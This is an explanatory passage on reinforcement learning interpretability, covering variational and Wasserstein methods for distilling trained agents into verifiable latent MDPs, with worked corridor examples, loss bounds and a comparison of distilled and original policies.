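The bounds above measure the error of a finished latent MDP but don't provide a way to find a good one. In their 2021 paper, Delgrange and colleagues train all the parts of a latent MDP together on recordings of a trained agent. They use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into short codes. An earlier method had used one to turn camera images into a table of states.

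### Variational state tabulation

In *Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation*, Corneil, Gerstner and Brea (2018) wanted an agent to plan a route through 3D mazes that it saw only as images. Planning with a table is fast, but at most 0.3% of the images in their mazes exactly matched one from an earlier episode, so a table with a row for every image would rarely use the same row twice.

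An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an input into a code, and the decoder reconstructs the input from that code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs probabilities for codes, and training also penalises codes that stray from an expected distribution. This distribution is usually fixed in advance. Corneil and colleagues instead predicted each code from the previous code and action, so the codes had to be predictable as well as informative. The cost for each step was

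reconstruction cost + transition cost − entropy.

The reconstruction loss is high when the decoder can't recover the image, and the transition loss is high when the prediction of the next code is poor. The entropy term favours an encoder that spreads out its probabilities. Each code is a string of bits, 32 in the maze experiments, and each string is one state in the table.

The method fills the table by counting moves between codes, and revises the counts as the encoder changes. Suppose the encoder first assigned three consecutive images to codes X, Y and Z, and later assigns the middle image to W. The method then subtracts one from the counts for X to Y and Y to Z, and adds one to the counts for X to W and W to Z.

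In one test, Corneil and colleagues trained agents for 400,000 steps, then added a teleporter from a dead end to a place near the reward. They steered each agent through it once. On average, the agents began using the teleporter regularly about 20,000 steps later. Without this demonstration, only two of five agents discovered it.

This method was for an agent that was still learning. It worked only with discrete actions, did not use rewards to form the codes, and produced neither a latent policy nor a bound on the model's error.

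### One training step

Delgrange and colleagues start with an agent that has finished learning. For the pendulum, whose model has 13 bits and three latent actions, one training step works as follows:

1. **Run the agent.** The agent acts in the original environment, and the method records the state s, action a, reward r and next state s′.
2. **Encode the states.** φ turns s and s′ into codes s̄ and s̄′. It copies the label bits and outputs a probability for each of the others, which the method then draws at random.
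3. **Encode the action.** The action encoder, q, assigns the torque a to one of the three latent actions, ā.
4. **Predict.** From s̄ and ā, the latent MDP predicts the next code and the reward.
5. **Decode.** A state decoder reconstructs s′ from s̄′, and ψ reconstructs the torque from s̄ and ā.
6. **Imitate.** The latent policy π̄ predicts ā from s̄ alone.

The method then adjusts all the networks to reduce their errors. After training, φ, ψ and R̄ always return their most likely output, which makes them deterministic. If the original actions are discrete, the method needs no action encoder or ψ, and π̄ predicts the agent's action directly.

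### Distortion and rate

Ideally, training would make the recorded runs as probable as possible under the latent model. Calculating that probability would require a sum over every sequence of codes that could have produced a run, which is usually intractable. Delgrange and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). This is the same as minimising distortion + rate, where

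distortion = −E[ log p(s′ | s̄′) + log ψ(a | s̄, ā) + log p(r | s̄, ā) ],

rate = E[ KL( φ(· | s′) ‖ P̄(· | s̄, ā) ) + KL( q(· | s̄, a) ‖ π̄(· | s̄) ) ].

p stands for the state decoder and the reward model. KL(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/Q) under P, which is zero only when P and Q are the same. The distortion measures how badly the model reconstructs the recorded step from the codes, and the rate measures how poorly the latent MDP and latent policy predict those codes.

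| Term | What it compares | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion, state | the recorded next state and its reconstruction | φ and the state decoder |
| Distortion, action | the recorded action and the output of ψ | φ, q and ψ |
| Distortion, reward | the recorded reward and the predicted one | φ, q and R̄ |
| Rate, transition | the next code and its prediction | φ, q and P̄ |
| Rate, policy | the encoded action and the latent policy's choice | φ, q and π̄ |

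Labels need no term because φ copies them.

The next table gives the lowest possible loss for several groupings, for the corridor agent that always goes right. It leaves out the reward and the reserved label bit, and uses natural logarithms.

| Latent states | Distortion | Rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state for everything | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| All four cells together, G | 1.13 | 0.44 | 1.57 |
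| A, B, G | 0.57 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| Five separate states | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The model with five states still has a positive rate because the agent slips unpredictably. The single-state model has a rate of zero because its next code is always the same.

Distortion and rate are only proxies for the local losses in the bounds. The rate uses the KL divergence instead of the transition loss's total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 guarantees a distance of at most 0.1. But the training averages are over states that the original agent visits, while the bounds require averages over states that the latent policy visits. Delgrange and colleagues therefore acknowledge that minimising the training objective does not necessarily provide the guarantees, and they measure the local losses separately.

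### How gradients pass through discrete codes

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. This fails for a bit, since a slight change in a weight usually leaves the bit as it was, and the gradient is zero. During training, Delgrange and colleagues replace each bit with a number between 0 and 1:

relaxed bit = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + x)/λ)).

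The network outputs α, and x is random noise from a logistic distribution. A true bit would be 1 if α + x is positive and 0 otherwise. The noise doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the method can calculate how the relaxed bit changes with α for any given x.

The temperature λ controls how close the relaxed bit is to a true one. Suppose α = 0 and x = 1, so the true bit is 1. At λ = 2/3, the relaxed bit is 0.82 and changes by about 0.22 for each unit of change in α. At λ = 0.1, it is 0.99995, but the rate of change is only 0.0005, which is almost too small a gradient to learn from. Training therefore starts at a high temperature, 2/3 for φ and 1/2 for P̄, and lowers it gradually. Under the published schedule, the temperature for φ is still about 0.25 after a million steps, so φ never trains on fully discrete bits. Latent actions use the same idea with one number for each action, which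 is called the Gumbel-softmax trick.

When the temperature reaches zero, P̄ predicts each bit of the next code independently of the others. This can be badly wrong. In the corridor, the codes are 00 for A, 01 for B and 10 for G. Going right in B leads to G with probability 0.45 and otherwise stays in B, so the first bit is 1 with probability 0.45 and the second with probability 0.55. Drawing them independently gives:

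| Next code | Correct probability | With independent bits |
|---|---|---|
| 00 (A) | 0 | 0.25 |
| 01 (B) | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 10 (G) | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 11 (no such state) | 0 | 0.25 |

Half the probability goes to codes that can't come next. Corneil and colleagues had the same problem, which is one reason they counted transitions. Delgrange and colleagues also discard the trained P̄ when they check the model's quality, and estimate the transition probabilities by counting over 200,000 simulated steps.

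Counting may also fix a problem with the rate. For discrete actions, the published formula for the rate compares the next code with a prediction averaged over the latent policy's actions. If an agent chooses "left" and "right" with equal probability, swapping the effects of the two actions leaves this average unchanged, so the rate can't show which action leads where. Separate counts for each action can reveal this, provided the agent takes both.

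### Posterior collapse

Variational autoencoders are prone to posterior collapse, where the encoder gives nearly every input the same code, or codes unrelated to the input. In Delgrange and colleagues' 2023 analysis, a CartPole model trained on the plain loss mapped every state to one latent state. Every action in that state led back to it, so the model could not be used to explain anything about the agent.

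The corridor shows how training can get stuck there. Splitting off the goal from a single latent state lowers the distortion by 0.48 but raises the rate by 0.44, so the total falls by only 0.04. The five-state model has a far lower total, but gradient descent has to reach it in small steps, and the first gains very little. A real decoder must also learn to use the code before the code can lower the distortion. A low total doesn't rule out collapse either, since *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) shows that a sufficiently powerful decoder can reach the same total with an empty code as with an informative one.

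Delgrange and colleagues use three remedies together. Two of them change the cost to

distortion + β × rate − α × entropy,

where α is now a weight, unrelated to the network output above.

- **Annealing.** β starts at 0, so the model can use informative codes without paying for them. In the corridor, splitting off the goal would then gain the full 0.48. β later rises towards 1.
- **Entropy bonus.** The entropy is highest when φ uses all the latent states equally often. Its weight α starts at 10 and later falls towards 0.
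- **Prioritised replay.** The method stores up to a million recorded steps and draws its training batches from them, favouring some steps over others.

In the paper's example, α and β keep their starting values for 10,000 steps. After 100,000 more, β has risen to 0.63 and α has fallen to 3.7. After 500,000, the loss is almost back to plain distortion plus rate. This return matters because the altered loss no longer gives a lower bound on the probability of the recorded runs.

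Delgrange and colleagues set replay priorities in one of two ways. The first favours steps from rarely used latent states. If 1,000 steps include 500 in one latent state and 10 in another, each step from the first state gets a priority of 2 and each step from the second gets 100. For the CartPole model, they sample steps in proportion to the cube root of the priority, so they draw a given step from the rarer state about 3.7 times as often as one from the more common state. The second way favours steps with a high loss. When they sampled all stored steps equally, the CartPole model collapsed to two latent states, and models of other tasks collapsed to one or a few.

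Annealing alone is often too weak to prevent posterior collapse. *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) reports that it is unreliable in models of text, where collapse is especially common.

The remedies also slow training. In the 2023 analysis, Delgrange and colleagues found that φ initially set all six learned bits of the CartPole code at random, regardless of the state. Random codes use every latent state equally often, so they receive the full entropy bonus while carrying no information. P̄ can match them by predicting coin flips, which again brings the rate to zero. The codes began to depend on the state only after about 400,000 steps, as β rose. Even then, the training objective does not guarantee that states with the same code have similar values. The next section describes a method based on optimal transport that addresses both problems.

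### Drift during imitation

The latent policy can also fail because it learns to imitate the agent only in states that the agent visits. Suppose a CartPole agent always keeps the pole within 2 degrees of upright. Because the latent policy receives only a coarse version of the state, it may react late and let the pole lean 5 degrees. The recordings contain no example of what to do at that angle, so the policy's next action may make the lean worse.

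Delgrange and colleagues propose two remedies, which can be combined. One is to train the original agent, or continue its training, from randomly chosen starting states, so that it learns to act well in more situations. This takes longer, but they consider the extra time acceptable because verification is slow anyway. Retraining an existing agent also changes it, so a latent MDP of the retrained version may explain the original agent's behavior incorrectly.

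The other remedy leaves the agent as it is and mixes the two policies while collecting data:

mixed policy = (1 − ε) × original policy + ε × latent policy.

With ε = 1/2, the latent policy chooses about half the actions. Its choices lead to states that the original agent would avoid, and the original agent's actions then show how to recover from them. During training, ε falls towards 0. This method works only if the original agent can recover from those states, so Delgrange and colleagues assume that it is already robust.

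### The five control tasks

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five control tasks. They trained the original agents with two standard algorithms, DQN for discrete actions and SAC for continuous ones.

| Task | Algorithm | Bits | Latent actions | Replay favours | Remedies for drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | DQN | 9 | same as original | rare latent states | none |
| MountainCar | DQN | 10 | same as original | rare latent states | none |
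| Acrobot | DQN | 13 | same as original | rare latent states | both |
| Pendulum | SAC | 13 | 3 | steps with a high cost | both |
| LunarLander | SAC | 16 | 5 | steps with a high cost | none |

Delgrange and colleagues trained five models per task, each with a different random seed. The plots in their extended abstract cover a million training steps. The distortion fell while the rate stayed above zero, so the models avoided collapse.

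The reward loss stayed low in every task, and the transition loss ended between 0.2 and 0.6 for most models. The researchers did not expect the transition loss to reach zero, since a finite model of a continuous environment always loses some precision, but these losses are still not small. The three-state corridor model, which includes an impossible two-step journey, had an estimated loss of 0.404.

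The latent policies did better, and their average return (the total reward in an episode) over 30 episodes eventually came close to that of the original agents. In their later comparison, Delgrange and colleagues note that some models needed the entire training budget to reach this level. The codes therefore preserve enough information to perform the task well. Similar returns are weaker evidence that the latent policy behaves like the original agent, because two policies can earn the same return in different ways.

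### Variational bisimulation without reconstruction

Reconstruction is a questionable goal when much of the state is irrelevant. The pendulum's state is only three numbers, all of which matter. A camera image of a road also shows the leaves on the trees, and a decoder that has to reproduce them needs a code that describes them. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, remove the decoder and train the latent state to predict only rewards and the next latent state. For each step, their method, VIBES, maximises

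log [ P̄(s̄′ | s̄, a) / P_adv(s̄′ | full history) ] + log p(r | s̄, a).

The adversary, P_adv, is a second network that predicts the next latent state from everything observed so far. If it predicts better than P̄, the current latent state lacks information that helps predict the next one. In the corridor model with three states, P̄ gives a probability of 0.45 for moving from B to G. An adversary would give zero when the history shows that the agent has only just entered B. Training would reduce this gap by changing the encoder to separate cells 3 and 4.

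Freed and colleagues prove that if the latent states can capture everything needed for both predictions, the best solutions group histories into a bisimulation. Their encoder adds a little random noise, so it can't meet this condition exactly. They prove that, with flexible enough prediction models, training then minimises the predictive information that the latent states miss, but they do not bound the resulting error in values. The proofs also don't show that the latent states leave out irrelevant details, since a latent state that kept the whole history would predict just as well. The pressure to discard details comes from the noise, which limits how much the latent state can hold.

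They tested VIBES on six simulated control tasks with background video, changing colours and a moving camera. Its mean return was 701, while DreamerV3, a leading method that reconstructs images, scored 277. Their own network trained to reconstruct, which is a fairer comparison, scored 417. Reconstruction was still slightly better on the walking task, with 639 against 574 for VIBES.

In another test, a simulated robot arm lifted a cube in front of scenes from real buildings. Each image was matched with the five others whose latent states were most similar to its own. With VIBES, 8% of these matches showed the same scene, compared with 41% with DreamerV3, so the VIBES states depended much less on the background.

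Delgrange and colleagues model an already trained agent, whereas VIBES trains agents to cope with distractions. The latent states in VIBES are lists of real numbers, so there is no finite table to inspect or verify. VIBES also has no labels, and it has no decoder that would let a reader look up what a latent state typically represents.

Discarding whatever doesn't affect the reward can also remove facts that an explanation needs. In the earlier package-carrying example, if the agent earned rewards only for deliveries, this could remove the drowning person.

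## Learning a latent MDP with optimal transport

The variational method reduces the local losses only indirectly, because its objective contains Kullback–Leibler divergences instead. In 2023, Delgrange and colleagues replaced it with the Wasserstein auto-encoded MDP (WAE-MDP), whose objective includes the local losses. They also wanted to fix posterior collapse, slow training and poor estimates of the latent transitions. The new method still produces a latent MDP, φ, ψ and a latent policy, so a reader can use the result in the same way.

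### Comparing steps by distance

Both methods compare two collections of steps, where each step consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The first collection comes from the trained agent acting in the original environment. The second comes from the latent policy running in the latent MDP, with each step decoded back into original states and actions. If the two collections match, the latent MDP reproduces the agent's behaviour.

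The variational method measures the match by how probable the recorded steps are under the model, whereas the WAE-MDP uses the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the model's steps would have to move to become the recorded ones. Finding the way to move the probability that minimizes this distance is called optimal transport.

Unlike total variation distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Wasserstein distance takes into account how far a prediction is from the true value. Suppose a pole always leans 2 degrees, one model always predicts 2.1 degrees, and another always predicts 40. Neither model ever predicts the true angle, so both have a total variation distance of 1 and an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 for the first model and 38 for the second, so training can use it to favor the closer model. The definition of the bisimulation distance also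 uses the Wasserstein distance.

### The four terms of the objective

Calculating the transport cost between the two collections directly is impractical. Delgrange and colleagues instead minimise

reconstruction + L_R + β × (L_P + W_ξ),

where β is a fixed weight and

reconstruction = E[ d(s, ŝ) + d(a, â) + d(s′, ŝ′) ].

Here ŝ, â and ŝ′ are the decoded versions of the recorded state, action and next state, and d is a distance.

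| Term | What it compares | What it mainly trains |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | the recorded step and its decoded version | φ, the action encoder, ψ and the state decoder |
| Reward loss, L_R | the recorded reward and the latent reward | φ and R̄ |
| Transition regulariser, L_P | the latent state that the environment leads to and the one that P̄ predicts | φ and P̄ |
| Steady-state regulariser, W_ξ | the agent's encoded steps and the latent policy's steps inside the latent MDP | P̄ and the latent policy |

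The reconstruction term keeps the latent states informative. Without it, a single latent state would be a perfect solution if all rewards were equal and there were no labels. L_R and L_P are the local losses from the bounds, but with one change. As in the variational method, training averages them over the original agent's visits instead of the latent policy's.

The steady-state regulariser reduces this difference by making the latent policy's long-run behaviour resemble the agent's. This term also trains the latent policy to imitate the agent. In the corridor, a latent policy that went left in A would stay there all the time, whereas the agent spends 41% of its time there, so W_ξ would be large.

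For the corridor agent that always goes right, we can work out the objective for several groupings. Let the cost of a wrongly decoded cell be 1, and let β = 1.

| Latent states | Reconstruction | L_R | L_P | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state for everything | 1.59 | 0.18 | 0 | 1.78 |
| All four cells together, G | 1.22 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.50 |
| A, B, G | 0.82 | 0 | 0.37 | 1.18 |
| Five separate states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

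W_ξ is zero in every row because a latent MDP weighted by the agent's visits has the same long-run share of time in each state as the agent. The exact model's total is zero under this objective, but 0.27 under the variational one because the slips are unpredictable. Separating the goal from the other cells now lowers the total by 0.28, compared with 0.04 before, so the objective more strongly favors leaving the single-state solution.

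If the weight β is above 2, separating the goal raises the total, even though the five-state model remains the best. A heavy weight on accurate transitions could therefore bring back the trap that the new objective was meant to remove.

### Training with two critics

L_P and W_ξ are both Wasserstein distances, and finding the cheapest transport plan for each batch of data would be slow. A standard result, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, gives another way to calculate the distance between two distributions P and Q:

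W(P, Q) = max [ E_P f(x) − E_Q f(x) ].

The maximum is over all functions f whose value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Delgrange and colleagues train a neural network, called a critic, to serve as f. The critic assigns a score to each sample, and training makes the difference between its average scores for the two distributions as large as possible.

The method has one critic for each regulariser. A round of training works as follows:

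1. **Draw recorded steps.** The method takes a batch of steps that the original agent made.
2. **Encode them.** φ turns s and s′ into latent states s̄ and s̄′, and the action encoder turns a into ā.
3. **Predict.** P̄ draws its own next latent state, s̄*, from s̄ and ā.
4. **Run the latent policy.** The latent policy acts inside the latent MDP, which produces a separate batch of latent steps.
5. **Score the transitions.** The transition critic compares the real s̄′ with the predicted s̄*. It also receives the original state and action.
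6. **Score the long-run behaviour.** The steady-state critic compares (s̄, ā, s̄*) with the steps from the latent policy's own run.
7. **Update the critics.** The method adjusts both critics to widen the differences in score, with a penalty when their scores change too steeply.
8. **Update the model.** After several critic updates, the method adjusts the other networks to reduce the reconstruction cost, the reward loss and the differences that the critics have found.

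The transition critic needs the original state as input because errors can cancel within a latent state. From cell 2, "right" leads to B with probability 0.9, while the three-state model predicts 0.45. If the critic scores B as 1 and A as 0, the expected scores differ by 0.45, which is the model's true error there. From cell 1, the model overestimates the probability of reaching B by the same amount, so the critic must reverse the scores. If the critic received only the latent state A, the errors from the two cells would average to zero.

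This arrangement also avoids a problem with the sampled estimate of L_P, which counts a random environment's own randomness as error even when the model is perfect. An ideal critic would detect no difference between such a model and the environment. In practice, the critic is a neural network that may miss a difference, in which case its score understates the loss. Delgrange and colleagues therefore still use the sampled estimate to assess the finished model.

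The method also still trains on relaxed bits. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2024) explains that the guarantee of closeness to the original applies as the temperature approaches zero.

### A chain with four states

The variational method estimated transitions poorly, partly because it predicted each bit of the next latent state independently. Delgrange and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chain of four states, each with a three-bit code. From the first state, the chain moves to the other three with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

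Let the first state have the code 000, and let the others have the codes 100, 010 and 011. The first bit of the next code is then 1 half the time, the second bit is 1 half the time, and the third is 1 a quarter of the time. A model that predicts the bits independently can get all three of these numbers right and still give the wrong next states:

| Next code | True probability | With independent bits |
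|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| 010 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 011 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 000 (staying put) | 0 | 3/16 |
| Codes that are not states | 0 | 3/8 |

For example, the probability of 100 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16. The true chain always leaves the first state, but the model stays there with probability 3/16. More than a third of the probability goes to the four codes that represent no state.

Such errors can lead to wrong answers to a user's questions. If the first bit stood for "goal" and the second for "unsafe", the model would assign probability 1/4 to reaching a state that is both, even though no such state exists.

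The WAE-MDP predicts each bit from the ones before it:

P̄(s̄′ | s̄, ā) = P̄(b₁ | s̄, ā) × P̄(b₂ | b₁, s̄, ā) × P̄(b₃ | b₁, b₂, s̄, ā).

Here b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the bits of the next code. The first bit is 1 with probability 1/2. If it is 1, the other two are always 0, so 100 has its correct probability of 1/2. If the first bit is 0, the second is always 1 and the third is 1 with probability 1/2, so 010 and 011 each have probability 1/4.

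This form can represent any distribution over codes, including those whose bits depend on each other. For the pendulum's 13-bit codes, a model with independent bits has 13 free parameters for each latent state and action, while an unrestricted distribution has 8,191. A neural network computes the conditional probabilities as needed, so the method does not have to store each one.

### Results on the five control tasks

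Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on the same five control tasks as before. It distilled policies up to 10 times faster than the variational method, and its latent models were generally better. The next table gives results for the models they went on to verify, with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Task | Latent states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 3.71 |
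| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 2.84 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 2.22 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.037 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.54 | 4.33 |

The value gap is the difference between the latent policy's value in the original environment and its value in the latent MDP, both from the start of an episode.

A transition loss of 0.40 means that, on average, the CartPole model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the latent state that actually comes next. For Acrobot, this probability is only 0.35. Acrobot has 16 times as many latent states as CartPole, so more latent states do not guarantee better predictions. A finer division also increases the number of possible next states.

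The sampled transition loss can be well above the true loss when the environment is random. But CartPole's physics is deterministic, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state, except when an episode restarts. With only one possible next state, the total variation distance is exactly 1 minus the probability that the latent model gives to that state, so the sampled loss of 0.40 is close to the true one. The remaining uncertainty comes from φ, which discards the exact position and speed of the cart and pole.

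### The label bound at a discount of 0.99

For the two published models with the smallest and largest state spaces, the label bound that Delgrange and colleagues proved in 2021, γL_P/(1 − γ), gives

CartPole: 0.99 × 0.400 / 0.01 = 39.6,

LunarLander: 0.99 × 0.131 / 0.01 = 13.0.

The label distance can never exceed 1, so neither bound rules out any possible value. The bound on events uses the same expression, so if the latent MDP gave a discounted crash probability of 0.05, the true value could be anything from 0 to 1. A useful bound needs a transition loss of about 0.01. LunarLander's loss is 13 times that, and CartPole's is 40 times.

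The losses bound the model's error over a single step. For example, allowing 0.01 for sampling error, the CartPole model's next-state probabilities are wrong by at most about 0.41 on average. This is hard to extend to many steps because the proof does not account for errors cancelling out.

The bound becomes informative at shorter horizons, falling below 1 when γ is less than 1/(1 + L_P), which is 0.71 for CartPole and 0.88 for LunarLander. With γ = 0.5, the bounds are 0.40 and 0.13. But an event ten steps away then counts only about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, so these bounds mostly concern the next few steps, while a CartPole episode can last for hundreds.

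The measured value gaps are much more encouraging. The theory rescales rewards to between −½ and ½, so values at this discount lie between −50 and 50. CartPole's gap of 3.71 is less than 4% of that range. LunarLander's measured gap of 0.037 is more than 50 times smaller than the 2.1 that its reward loss alone adds to the value bound.

The gaps are not comparable between tasks, though. LunarLander's rewards for landing and crashing are much larger in magnitude than those for most other steps. Scaling them all to fit between −½ and ½ leaves most rewards, and many values, close to zero. A gap 100 times smaller than CartPole's therefore doesn't mean that the model is 100 times better.

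The gap also measures error in only one quantity, the discounted return from the start. Like the corridor model with its impossible two-step journey, the CartPole model could be right on average but wrong about timing, such as when the pole starts to lean. Anyone using the model to answer a particular question would have to measure its error on that question too, by running the latent policy in the original environment and comparing the result with the model's prediction.

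### Agents that cannot see the full state

Computing φ in a WAE-MDP requires the original state. Many agents, such as a robot whose camera can't see around corners, observe only part of that state. Avalos and colleagues extended the method to this setting with the Wasserstein Belief Updater, in which the agent keeps a belief about which latent state it is in.

Suppose the corridor agent has a camera that shows only whether it is in A, B or G. After entering B and taking one step there without leaving, it is in cell 4 with probability 0.9, as before. After it goes right again, but before it checks the camera, the probabilities are 0.01 for cell 3, 0.18 for cell 4 and 0.81 for the goal. If the camera still shows B, the agent can't be at the goal, and dividing the other two probabilities by their sum gives 5% for cell 3 and 95% for cell 4.

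This calculation requires the transition probabilities and the probability of each observation in each state. Avalos and colleagues learn both with a WAE-MDP by treating each observation as part of the state. An exact update would still have to sum over the whole latent space at every step, so they train another neural network, the belief network, to approximate the update. The agent's policy takes the belief network's output as its input. Training alternates between the latent model, the belief network and the policy.

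A recurrent network, the usual alternative, learns whatever helps the agent earn rewards, but it isn't guaranteed to retain all the information the agent needs. Avalos and colleagues train their belief network only to reproduce the correct belief update. They prove that when the network's error and the model's losses are small, the beliefs are suitable for learning the optimal values.

The method assumes that the true state is visible during training, though not afterwards. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, and a laboratory could fit a robot with extra sensors. The main drawback for explanation is that the policy no longer takes a single latent state as input. Two agents in the same latent state can act differently if their beliefs differ, so a table listing an action for each latent state no longer describes the policy.

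### One latent model for each room

Distillation creates a latent policy that imitates the original agent, and any difference between the two weakens the explanation. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training the policy on the latent states from the beginning, so the latent policy is the agent itself.

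The environments consist of rooms connected by a known map, such as a warehouse where a robot delivers a package while avoiding forklifts and workers. The map is easy to write down, but the movements inside each room are too complicated to model by hand. For each exit of each room, the method trains a latent MDP and a latent policy for leaving through that exit without a collision. In the 2024 version, *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, training alternates between improving the policy with DQN and improving the abstraction.

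A planner then decides which exit to aim for in each room. Suppose one route to the target crosses three rooms, each with a success probability of 0.95, and another crosses two rooms, each with a success probability of 0.9. Ignoring discounting, the first route succeeds 86% of the time and the second 81%, so the planner should choose the first, even though it crosses more rooms. These probabilities come from the latent models. The planner also has to account for the agent aiming for one door but leaving through another.

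The best exit from a room can depend on how the agent entered. In one example from Delgrange and colleagues, the policy for the right-hand exit leads to a bad state from one entrance, while the policy for the upper exit works from there. A planner that uses only the current room can't distinguish the entrances, so it needs some memory. They prove that a small amount is enough, and that they can find an optimal planner by solving an MDP whose size depends on the map and not on the number of states inside the rooms.

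They also prove that if each room's transition loss is small, the latent models accurately predict the success of the whole journey. This lets them train on each room separately and reuse the results in other maps. However, the losses depend on where the agent and the obstacles are when the agent enters a room. This depends on the planner, which does not exist yet during training. In 2024, Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimated the entrance probabilities under a planner that chooses exits at random.

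They tested the approach in a grid world with moving adversaries and, in 2025, also in a version of the video game Doom in which the agent sees images. DQN alone could not find a policy that reached the target in the grid world, even with extra rewards to guide it. The two-level controller reached the target with high probability, and its success rates were close to those the latent models predicted.

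This structure is convenient for explanation because it has two levels of detail. The upper level shows a route through a few rooms with the probability of success in each, and the latent MDP of a single room shows what could go wrong there. But the method can't explain an agent already trained in another way, as distillation is meant to.

### World models that change with the agent

Training a policy and a latent model together creates another problem, because the local losses measure the model's error only in the states the current policy visits. A new policy may visit other states, where the model could be much worse. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) addresses this with safe policy improvement, a family of methods that accept a new policy only if it performs at least as well as the old one.

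They keep each new policy within a limited distance of the previous one, so that it visits similar states, and minimise the reward and transition losses so that the latent states stay suitable for choosing actions. They prove that the policy improves steadily and converges under these conditions. Their algorithm uses the latent model only to shape the agent's representation. On Atari games, it matched and often beat both PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and DeepMDP. A variant called DreamSPI, which instead learns by planning inside the model, seems feasible but needs too much data to be practical.

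Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes verifying the agent throughout its life. Delgrange calls training first and verifying later conceptually unsatisfactory, and cites the 2021 and 2023 distillation methods as examples. Delgrange also describes current estimates of the abstraction error as "conservative and often static". The CartPole bound of 39.6 is clearly conservative. A static estimate is computed from one set of recordings and stays the same when the agent's behaviour or the environment changes.

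In one of Delgrange's examples, a delivery robot has trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse and then finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data didn't include the forklifts that drive there. A low average loss would hide this error, as it would in any rarely visited state. Delgrange proposes to estimate the error separately for different parts of the environment, update the estimates as the robot collects data, and mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough evidence.

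Under the proposal, a large language model would also write a small program when the agent meets an unfamiliar situation. The program would describe how the environment might work, in a language that verification software can read. The software would check the program against the agent's requirements and return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise it. A program with named variables would probably be easier for a person to understand than a table of bit strings. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda without experiments, and warns that the generated programs may be inconsistent and that repeated verification may be too slow.

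## What a latent MDP shows about the original agent

Distillation produces a latent policy that imitates the original network. The loss bounds and verification results apply only to this distilled policy. Delgrange and colleagues write "No guarantee" beside the original in their slides. Anyone who uses the latent MDP to explain the original network therefore needs separate evidence that the two agents behave alike.

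### Similar scores, different behaviour

Suppose the corridor agent hesitates in cell 3, where it goes left one time in five, and always goes right in the other cells. A latent policy on A, B and G can't copy this, because it has to treat cells 3 and 4 alike. This agent spends five ninths of its time in B in cell 3, so it goes left in B with probability 5/9 × 1/5 = 1/9. A latent policy that matches this average behaves as follows:

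| | Original agent | Distilled policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going left in cell 3 | 20% | 11% |
| Chance of going left in cell 4 | 0 | 11% |
| Average lap | 6.00 steps | 6.03 steps |

The two agents score almost the same. Averaged over the original agent's state visits, their action probabilities differ by only 0.04. But someone who read the latent policy would wrongly conclude that the original agent sometimes turns back one step before the goal.

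### Running the distilled policy instead

One way to avoid the problem is to replace the original network with the distilled policy, so that the model describes the agent that acts. This need not reduce performance, since Delgrange and colleagues report that their distilled policies recovered the original agents' returns and sometimes exceeded them. Their explanation is that a neural policy may choose different actions in two almost equivalent states, while the distilled policy must choose the same action in both if φ merges them. Distillation can therefore remove some of the original's sensitivity to small changes in its input.

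The new agent is still not fully readable. Its policy is a finite table, but φ is a neural network that has to run at every step. We can explain why the agent chose action 2 by saying it was in latent state 0110101, but explaining why it was in that state requires explaining φ. The latent transitions are also approximate, so the model can be wrong about the consequences of an action.

Replacing the agent doesn't help someone investigate what the original has already done. If distillation removes a flaw that caused a crash, the distilled policy is a better controller, but it explains the crash less well because it no longer has that flaw.

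### Measuring agreement with the original

The alternative is to keep the original agent and treat the latent MDP as a surrogate for it. This requires measuring how well the surrogate agrees with the original. Average return is a weak test of this agreement, as the hesitating agent shows.

A stricter test is to run the original agent and record how often the distilled policy would have chosen a different action. Suppose both policies are deterministic, actions are discrete, and the policies disagree once in 1,000 steps on average. A 200-step episode then contains 0.2 disagreements on average, so the chance of at least one is at most 20%. An episode without disagreements would have been the same for both agents, so the probability of any event within an episode can differ between them by at most 0.2.

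This is a worst case, since many disagreements have no lasting effect. Still, guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.01 would require fewer than one disagreement in 20,000 steps.

It is often easier to test a specific claim on the original agent directly. If the latent MDP predicts that the agent almost never fails, one can run the original and count its failures. If it completes 300 independent episodes without failing, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This supports one of the latent MDP's predictions and leaves the others untested. Delgrange and colleagues compare the original and distilled policies by their returns, which was enough because they wanted to verify the distilled policy.

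### The dispute over surrogate explanations

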